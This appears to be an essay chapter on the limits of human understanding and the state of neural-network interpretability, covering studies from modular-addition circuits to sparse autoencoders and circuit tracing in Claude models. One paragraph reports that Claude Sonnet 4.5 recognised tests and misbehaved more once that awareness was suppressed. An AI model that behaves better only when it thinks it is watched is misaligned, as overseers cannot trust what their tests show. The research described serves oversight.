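Training might enlarge a person's mental capacity or give her better ideas to use with the capacity she has. The evidence that it enlarges capacity is poor. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from studies of working-memory training. People improved at tasks like the ones they had practised, but showed no convincing gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic compared with people who had done some other training. John Jerrim and colleagues tested chess lessons in a trial in 100 English primary schools, with about 4,000 pupils. A year later, the lessons had raised maths scores by 0.01 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

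Teaching a specific idea about causes works much better than teaching critical thinking in general. Martin Schwichow and colleagues (2016) pooled 72 studies in which teachers taught pupils to change one variable at a time and keep the rest the same. The average gain was 0.61 standard deviations, which puts a typical trained pupil ahead of about 73 per cent of untrained ones. Philip Abrami and colleagues (2015) found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations from teaching critical thinking.

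Some of these gains carry over to new problems. Zhe Chen and David Klahr (1999) taught children to run fair tests. Seven months later, the ten-year-olds still did better than untaught children on different materials, but children a year younger did not. Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett (1991) taught students a statistical rule using examples from either sport or ability testing. At first the students applied it equally well to both subjects. Two weeks later they did worse on the one they hadn't practised, but still better than untrained students.

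The evidence on accumulation is encouraging but more limited. Sterman (2010) reported that MIT students did considerably better on the department store problem after a short course on systems, but this was a before-and-after comparison, which is weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

These studies used problems with a handful of variables, so we can't assume that the gains extend to a system as large as a language model. Changing one thing at a time can also mislead people when parts interact. If two parts of a machine back each other up, an engineer who switches off only one at a time will see no effect, and may wrongly conclude that neither matters. She has to test parts in combination, and even ten parts have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

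### A trillion parts in twenty steps

In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), Herbert Simon explained how people can understand systems with far more than four parts. He imagined a building that loses no heat to the outside, with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. To predict the building's temperatures over the next few days, someone therefore needs only one temperature for each room. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them.

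Suppose a person can consider four parts at a time. Once she understands how four parts work together, she can treat them as one unit, then group four such units into a larger one, and so on. Two levels cover 16 parts, ten cover about a million, and twenty cover about a trillion (4²⁰). Starting from the top, she can reach any of the trillion parts in twenty steps without thinking about more than four things at once.

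She may still be unable to study the whole system. Counting every level, it contains about 367 billion groups of four, which would take her 11,600 years at one second each. She can finish only if most of the groups are copies of one another, so that studying one covers all its copies.

Her method also depends on good summaries. From a room's temperature, she can work out nearly everything she needs to know about its cubicles. If someone props open all the doors and turns on fans, air from each cubicle reaches the other rooms directly, and she can no longer predict much from a single number per room. Small losses also add up over many levels. If each summary keeps 99 per cent of what matters to the level above, and the losses compound, she has 82 per cent left after twenty levels. If each keeps 95 per cent, she has 36 per cent left, and if each keeps 90 per cent, she has 12 per cent.

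Weak interactions can also matter because there are so many of them. Each part has three neighbours in its group and more than a trillion parts outside the group. Suppose each outside part has a billionth of a neighbour's influence. If the outside influences push in random directions, they mostly cancel out and typically add up to about a thousandth of one neighbour's influence. If they all push the same way, they add up to about 1,100 times one neighbour's influence, and studying the group reveals almost nothing about what the part will do.

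The method can still work when interactions are strong. If a lamp lights whenever an odd number of a trillion switches are on, flipping any switch changes the lamp, so she can't ignore any of them. But she can divide the switches into groups of four, record only whether an odd number in each group are on, and then combine those results four at a time in the same way. She needs each group to have a short summary that captures everything about it that affects the rest of the system. Experiments would have to show whether trained neural networks have parts like that.

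### Borrowing other people's knowledge

Most of the knowledge people rely on is in other people's heads. Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach call this the community of knowledge in *The Knowledge Illusion* (2017). A driver can rely on a mechanic, who relies on an engineer, who relies on a metallurgist. Keil (2010) argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists' explanations may be nearly as patchy as everyone else's, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others understand.

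This arrangement leads people to mistake the community's understanding for their own. Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told people about invented natural phenomena, such as a newly discovered rock that glows. People said they understood a phenomenon better when they were told that scientists understood it, even though they had learned nothing about how it worked. The effect disappeared when they were told that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get. A regulator who hears that a company's researchers understand a model should therefore be wary of feeling that she understands it too.

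A community also has to pass its knowledge on to new members. As a field grows, newcomers must either study for longer or learn a narrower part of it, a problem the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. In a 2009 study of American patents, he found that the age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years each decade. Inventors also became more specialised, and the average team grew by about 17 per cent a decade.

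Specialists then need to talk to one another, and the number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the team. A team of ten has 45 possible pairs, while a team of a hundred has 4,950. Teams avoid most of these conversations by using Simon's method again and splitting the work into parts that hardly affect each other. This works only to the extent that the problem can be split that way.

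The same progress also takes more research than it used to, by one widely used measure. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that, across the American economy, the growth produced by a given amount of research halved about every 13 years.

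These figures measure growth per researcher, which may fall for reasons unrelated to how hard things are to understand. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) followed American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher rose. A patent isn't the same as an insight either, so neither study can show whether understanding itself now takes more effort.

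### Can a group understand what none of its members does?

In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom had the expertise to justify the whole result. He thought that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or the community is what knows. If a community can know things, it is natural to say that it can understand them too, as long as its members can together pass the tests of understanding.

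The opposite answer is that understanding requires somebody to see how the pieces fit together. Some medical papers had shown that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and others had shown that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white in the cold, have unusually thick blood. Hardly anyone had read both sets of papers, and nobody had suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil until the information scientist Don Swanson did in 1986. A small trial later found that it helped some patients. Before Swanson made the connection, the medical community had every piece of the explanation but couldn't have used it to predict anything.

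I think a group can understand more than any of its members, but only if someone connects what they each know. That person has the same small working memory as everyone else, so she needs summaries short enough to compare and accurate enough to rely on, rather than everything each specialist knows. The group can therefore understand far more than any one member when the subject divides into parts that can be understood separately, but perhaps not much more when it doesn't.

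Members of a group may each assume that someone else has dealt with a part that is actually missing. In the early 1980s, mathematicians announced that they had classified all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large family of symmetries. The proof ran to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. One long part remained unfinished until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing proof in over 1,200 pages. The theorem turned out to be true, and the gap harmed nobody. If teams of engineers left a similar gap in their account of an AI system, they might well not discover it until an accident happened.

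## Causal explanations and proofs for small neural networks

A person can study a large network in stages only if its parts have short, accurate summaries. Researchers have found such summaries for a few very small networks, most of them trained to do arithmetic.

### Addition on a circle

A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the count starts again from 0 when it reaches 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to do this on a 113-hour clock (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The transformer had one attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the input, and one layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

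Nobody gave the network a method. When Nanda and colleagues examined its weights, they found that it had learned to add with trigonometry:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle, stored as the cosine and sine of an angle.
2. It multiplies and combines these values to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together.
3. It gives every possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and that answer's own angle. The score is highest when the two match.
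4. It does this on several circles at once and adds up the scores.

On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300°, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 3 is at 90°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The cosine of the combined angle is the product of the cosines minus the product of the sines, or (0.5 × 0) − (−0.87 × 1) = 0.87. Its sine is (−0.87 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5. The angle with that cosine and sine is 30°, which is the position of 1.

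The network needs several circles because 113 numbers lie close together on a single circle. If the numbers lie in order around one circle, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. The network uses five circles, on which successive numbers lie 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. On the circle with jumps of 14, the right answer's neighbour scores only 0.71, but an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because eight jumps of 14 come to 112 places, one short of a full turn. That wrong answer scores −0.99 on the circle with jumps of 35. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

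Regular patterns in the weights might have been a by-product of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network and measured how its loss changed from a very low initial value (about 0.00000024).

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | Loss rises by 3%; accuracy doesn't change |
| Remove any one of the five circles from the output | Loss rises significantly |
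| Remove everything except the five circles from the output | Loss falls by 70% |
| Remove the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry the five cosines and sines | Loss rises to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly (4.73) |

The third result is the most convincing. Deleting everything the explanation left out made the network perform better, so the network can't have depended on those parts.

The explanation also accounted for grokking, the delayed jump in performance. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through them. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circles gradually formed, but its answers to new sums remained poor. Then a training rule that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues tracked this process by testing how well the partly trained network did using only its five final circles. However,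 they could identify those circles only after training finished, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

They describe the network as fully reverse-engineered. That is nearly right by the practical tests of understanding, since they could predict the effects of many changes to it. But the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and the formulas fitted 79 of the neurons less well than the rest.

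### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. One had ordinary attention and learned the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight. This network also got every sum right but used a different method.

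They call that method the Pizza. The network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On an ordinary clock, 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1, and their three midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Every total has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, like finding which slice of a pizza an olive is on. It can do this with averages and absolute values, whereas the Clock method requires multiplication.

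The Pizza method, unlike the Clock, has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their totals differ. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident in its answer when two numbers are nearly opposite, and this one was. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and it got every sum wrong for pairs a certain distance apart. With three circles its accuracy was 91 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the Clock network.

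Someone who tested only the answers could not have told the two networks apart. An engineer who understood the Clock could not have predicted how the other network would fail when damaged. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of attention, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched when attention had a larger role.

Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues studied followed neither method cleanly. Of the one-layer networks that got every sum right, only 34 per cent passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or twisted curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those for later work. So even for addition, a full explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task.

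Later papers suggest that the solutions may have more in common than this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that a single abstract method underlies them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

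Multiplication looked much harder to explain. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on it used every possible circle, with no small set standing out. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the networks looked this complicated because researchers had analysed multiplication with a tool made for addition. On a clock with seven hours, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The number 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, so their product is the fifth power, which is 5. (2 × 6 is 12, which is 5 on this clock.) Putting the numbers in this order turns multiplication into addition, and a few circles are again enough.

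This bears on the claim that AI will exceed what people can understand, because a network that seemed to have no simple explanation turned out to have one, in terms mathematicians had known for centuries. Other networks may have no such explanation.

### Swapping values between runs

Nanda and colleagues designed their checks for one kind of network, but Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) offer a general test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A researcher proposes a simple causal model and matches each of its variables with a separate group of neurons. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if setting a variable in the model always has the same effect on the answer as setting the matching neurons to the corresponding value.

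Suppose a network adds three numbers from 0 to 9, and a researcher thinks that one part of it holds the sum of the first two. She runs it on 1, 2, 3 and gets 6. She runs it on 4, 5, 6 and records the activity of that part. Then she runs it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replaces the part's activity with the recording. If she is right, the part now stands for 9 instead of 3, and the network will add the last number and answer 12. If the part held only the first number, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the network made no use of the part, the answer would still be 6.

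An answer of 12 isn't conclusive, because every number in the recorded run is 3 higher than its counterpart, so a part that held the sum of any two of them would also give 12. A recording from 4, 5, 9 would distinguish the researcher's hypothesis from the alternatives. The hypothesis still predicts 12, but a part that held the sum of the first and last numbers would give 4 + 9 + 2 = 15. Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, and here there are a million pairs. On larger networks, researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the share of swaps that match the prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this share to measure how closely a model fits.

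The older method trained a small program, called a probe, to read information from the neurons, but the network may not use that information. Swapping changes the neurons, so it can show whether the information affects the answer.

Geiger and colleagues applied their test to networks that judge how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT got 88 per cent of difficult cases right, while one with an older design got 46 per cent. Using the swaps, Geiger and colleagues found that the BERT network partly followed a step-by-step logical procedure, comparing matching words and phrases and then combining the results. They found no such structure in the older network. They saw this as an answer to Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about whether people could explain complex networks causally,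 though it is only a partial answer because the procedure did not fully fit the BERT network.

### Many explanations for one network

A hypothesis can pass every swap and still be misleading. Suppose the part holds copies of the first two numbers, and the network adds all three at the end. Replacing 1 and 2 with 4 and 5 again gives 12, and the hypothesis will pass for all million pairs. The researcher could also choose the copies of the last two numbers and "confirm" that the network adds those first. To check whether the part holds only a sum, she could compare it in runs that begin 4, 5 and 3, 6. It should look the same in both, because both pairs add up to 9.

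In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where more than one explanation fit the same network. They studied networks that had learned simple logical functions and were so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

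This does limited harm if the rival explanations predict the same result for every possible change to the network. If their predictions differ, researchers can run an experiment to distinguish them, and Méloux and colleagues point to a framework for checking an explanation in several independent ways. But nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a large network, so a researcher may never learn that hers had a rival.

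Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A variable's value is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information, so researchers use a mathematical mapping to isolate it before they swap it. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task perfectly fits every network that solves that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can still lead to any output.

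If each input puts a layer in a different state, a complicated mapping can identify the input from that state, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set the layer to a state that produces that output. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the mapping performs.

Sutter and colleagues showed that computers can find such mappings in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". They hypothesised that the network detects the order in which the names appear and uses it to predict the next name. With a complicated mapping, this hypothesis passed 100 per cent of swaps even on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Not every algorithm could be made to fit in practice. In another experiment, one stayed near 50 per cent with every mapping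 they tried, which they attribute to the limited power of their most complicated mapping.

The usual reply is to allow only linear mappings, which scale the neurons' activities and add them up. Sutter and colleagues' own results partly support this reply. On the sentences about names, linear mappings scored close to perfect only once a model had finished training, and their scores roughly tracked its ability to do the task. But Sutter and colleagues object that networks seem to store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear mapping would miss, and that nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

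A better reply may be to count the mapping as part of the explanation. Researchers who used probes faced the same problem, and some measured a probe's description length along with its accuracy. If a one-line algorithm needs a mapping as long as the network, the full explanation is no shorter than the network, and a person who has read the algorithm still can't predict what the network will do.

Finding an explanation is difficult too. A circuit might include any subset of a network's neurons, and 512 neurons have 2⁵¹² subsets, a number with 155 digits. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable, meaning that no known method can keep the running time from exploding as networks grow. Some less ambitious versions are manageable. These results concern the worst case, and Nanda and colleagues did find their circuit,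 helped by its regular patterns. Other researchers are trying to automate the search with guarantees about the circuits it finds, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Proof is a stricter test of an explanation than swapping. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of a network into proofs that it is accurate. A proof has to hold in every case, so they had to assume that everything the explanation left out reduced accuracy as much as possible. A plausible but false explanation therefore proves very little about the network's accuracy.

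Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. Each network gave a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, then copied whichever number had the most weight. For instance, if the two largest numbers were 20 and 21, 21 would get about 77 per cent of the weight.

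Anyone can prove the network's exact accuracy without understanding it by running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Gross and colleagues shortened the proof. They first used the network's structure, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, to show that if the network got the relevant inputs with at most three different numbers right, it had to get the rest right too. They then used the full explanation of how the network works to avoid checking those inputs individually.

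| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 141 trillion | 99.92% | About 1.07 billion |
| Use the network's structure | About 34 million | 95.3% | About 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% | About 8,000 |

If an explanation has the structure right, its unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely. Running the network on every input leaves over a billion dimensions unexplained, because the network gives 64 scores to each of the 16.8 million inputs. In general, proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained were shorter.

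Measuring understanding requires looking at both a proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees, since "the accuracy is at least zero" has a very short proof. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be better for networks that matched the explanation more closely. So a researcher can judge an explanation by how much accuracy it proves and how little calculation the proof needs.

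By that standard, Gross and colleagues understood their networks well but far from completely. The proof based on their fullest explanation was about 67 million times shorter than one that runs every input, but it guaranteed only 70 per cent accuracy for networks that were almost never wrong. They also found no short way to prove what the copying step does.

The method stalled on small errors. The network multiplies several tables of weights together to decide how much each number counts. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each table with a simpler, nearly identical one. The resulting errors stayed small, but they didn't know why, so they had to assume that the errors would build on one another, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. This obstacle differs from the one Suzuki and Wang identified, because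 Gross and colleagues only wanted to prove that the network was accurate, not to describe everything it did. They suggest giving up certainty and asking how errors typically behave, which would bring the method closer to ordinary testing.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to judge any causal explanation of a network, and a few researchers have used them that way. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, which two earlier teams had explained. The earlier explanations yielded no useful guarantee of accuracy. A fuller one guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input.

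Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) re-examined the Pizza. Earlier work had shown what its layer of neurons computes, but not how. Yip and colleagues needed to fill this gap in one of the field's best-studied explanations before they could prove anything about the layer. They found that each neuron calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the layer adds these areas to approximate the total area.

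### Complete data on a known machine

All these researchers had complete access to their networks, but that access didn't produce the explanations. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how much complete data would reveal about a machine that people already understand, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had photographed the chip's circuits and built a simulation that shows the state of every wire and all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulated chip and studied it with standard methods from neuroscience.

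They removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Transistors carry out simple operations such as adding, and none of them is specific to a game, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might have concluded that some were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

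The other methods misled Jonas and Kording in similar ways. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, but had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for finding which regions influence which got several connections right, but missed that the accumulator, which stores results, influences the chip's other small memories. When they reduced all the activity to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. These results did not reveal what electrical engineering students learn about the chip, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out on a few stored numbers, and fetches the next.

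The methods failed even though they included an intervention, removing transistors, as well as passive observation. This was partly because a game uses nearly everything on the chip at once. Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single calculation. The networks that learned addition or picked the largest number did repeat a single calculation, which is a good reason to expect that a chatbot will be harder to explain.

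They also lacked a hypothesis at the right level. They thought the right structure would be fairly easy to test once someone proposed it, but the number of possible structures is enormous. Nanda and colleagues could recognise what they found because the trigonometry was already known. Jonas and Kording advised neuroscientists to try their methods on machines with a known design before trusting them on brains. AI researchers can do the same by building networks to a chosen design and checking whether their methods recover it.

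## How much of large language models has been explained

Unlike the addition networks, a large language model uses the same weights to translate, write code and answer questions about history. Researchers first hoped to describe such models one neuron at a time, but many neurons responded to several seemingly unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. After finding similar neurons in a small language model, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to study.

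### More concepts than neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by packing unrelated ones together. Two neurons, for example, could store three concepts as follows:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Violins | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the number in that concept's row, adds the two results, and treats anything below zero as absent. If a text mentions only tax, tax scores (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87) = 1, while dogs and violins both score −0.5. If it mentions dogs and tax, their patterns add together and each scores 0.5. If it mentions all three, the patterns cancel out and the network loses all three concepts. Packing therefore works well only when the concepts rarely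 occur together. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks learn to pack concepts under those conditions.

Someone who watches only the first neuron sees −0.5 for both tax and violins, so they can't tell which the text is about. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a similar arrangement with five concepts in two neurons. If a real model packs thousands of concepts into each group of neurons, describing the neurons one at a time won't reveal much.

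### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers tried to undo the packing by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of patterns of activity across the neurons, called features, and rebuilds the model's activity by adding up a few of them. Let *x* be the activity of the neurons, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on the patterns, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on the amount of each, which can't be negative. Training tries to make this total as small as possible:

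|*x* − (*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …)|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first part measures how much the rebuilt activity differs from the original. The second part penalises the total amount used, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

The penalty matters because several recipes may produce the same activity. In the example above, one unit of tax produces (−0.5, 0.87). So does a mix of one unit of dogs, two of tax and one of violins, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The first recipe uses one unit in total and the second uses four, so training favours tax alone.

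With this method, Anthropic's researchers turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. In 2024 they extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's answers identified it as the bridge. The list of features was incomplete, since the model could name every London borough but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, as saying that much of what is in neural networks may be like dark matter, which nobody can observe.

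### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features shows which concepts a model is using, but not how it gets from one to the next. Circuit tracing is a method for finding those steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained about 30 million features to stand in for the model's neurons, then measured how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word.

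One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out the state first. The trace contained these steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital.
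3. The Texas features and the capital features together activate features that push it towards saying "Austin".
4. A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

So the model both reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut. To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they put in features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". These swaps work much like the ones Geiger and colleagues used on smaller networks. The results are good evidence that the model uses the Texas features as the trace suggests, since someone who knew only that the model says "Austin" couldn't have predicted them.

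The trace leaves out a lot. When features replaced the neurons entirely, the model's most likely next word stayed the same only about half the time. For each prompt, the researchers therefore added correction terms to make up the difference between the features' output and the neurons', but they couldn't explain what those terms did. They also took the model's attention to earlier words as given, so the trace doesn't explain how the model selected those words.

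Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even those show only a small part of what the model did. Anthropic said a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. People now ask models to read whole books and work on a task for hours, so tracing at that speed can cover only samples of that work.

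### Random networks and narrower aims

Some features may reflect the training text more than the model. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and common interpretability scores often failed to distinguish the resulting features from those of trained models. One suggested reason is that the text itself has many features packed together, and a random network largely preserves that structure. The word "dollar" produces different activity from the word "river" even in a random network, so a feature for dollars may look meaningful without being part of any learned calculation.

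This means that a list of sensible feature labels is weak evidence of understanding. The Dallas result still stands, because Lindsey and colleagues changed the features and the model's answer changed. The random-network study also found features in trained models that clearly came from learning, and it recommended comparing every new method's results with those from an untrained network.

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activity was better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in people's requests to a chatbot, including kinds of request that the classifier hadn't seen. They made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had co-written the study of addition on a 113-hour clock. In December 2025 he and his colleagues set out a "pragmatic" approach. They would choose problems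 that matter for safety, measure progress on a concrete task, and use the simplest method that worked, rather than try to reverse-engineer whole models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity in the model linked to recognising a test, and when they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The researchers learned something useful about their tests without explaining most of the model. But they couldn't be sure they had suppressed all of its awareness of being tested, so the true rate of misbehaviour might still have been higher.

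### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, had helped to spread the idea he now rejects. In 2020 he and Olah presented a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he has never seen another circuit of that kind.

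He also looked again at the pictures that activated the cat-and-car neuron and asked what single thing it might detect. He saw almost at once that it was a V shape, according to extracts in the newsletter thezvi. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and so does the front of a car seen from an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. He has found more than a hundred other neurons in the network that detect a pose common to different objects.

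People can find a common theme in almost any list if they look long enough. Hyperdimensional invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and cigarette-wrapping machines, then reveals that they all come from Italy. A theme found afterwards needs to predict how the neuron responds to untried pictures. The pool table and the round shapes are encouraging because someone who thought the neuron detected cats or cars would not have expected them.

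Cammarata attributes much of what remains hard to interpret in InceptionV1 to its design. When he updated the design but kept the size and the training images the same, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. Under the superposition hypothesis, the smaller networks should instead have packed unrelated things together.

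Cammarata thinks most of the neurons that still seem to have several meanings come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out from one pattern to related ones during training. One neuron in a language model started by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its responses would seem arbitrary to someone who hadn't watched it develop. In another model, a neuron responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them.

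### What the percentages measure

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The 90 per cent figure is his most widely repeated, and many commentators compared it with a 2023 result, when he and colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He has since re-examined 500 random neurons from that model, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70 per cent had just one main meaning.

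| Share | Model | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | Neurons whose written explanation let GPT-4 predict their activity closely enough to pass a threshold |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, a random 500 neurons | Neurons judged to have one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles judged to have one main job |

The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent therefore reflects changes in both the model and the measure, and thezvi warns against reading it as a like-for-like improvement. Counting poles also raises the figure, because a neuron that goes up for tax and down for violins would count as two poles with one function each, although a person watching the neuron would still have to remember both.

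The comparison within GPT-2 XL is better because it involves only one model. Sampling error isn't the problem, since choosing 500 neurons at random would shift the 70 per cent figure by only about four points either way. But predicting a neuron's activity is much harder than naming its main meaning. A person might correctly say that a neuron is about ships and still not know which sentences about ships will activate it, or how strongly.

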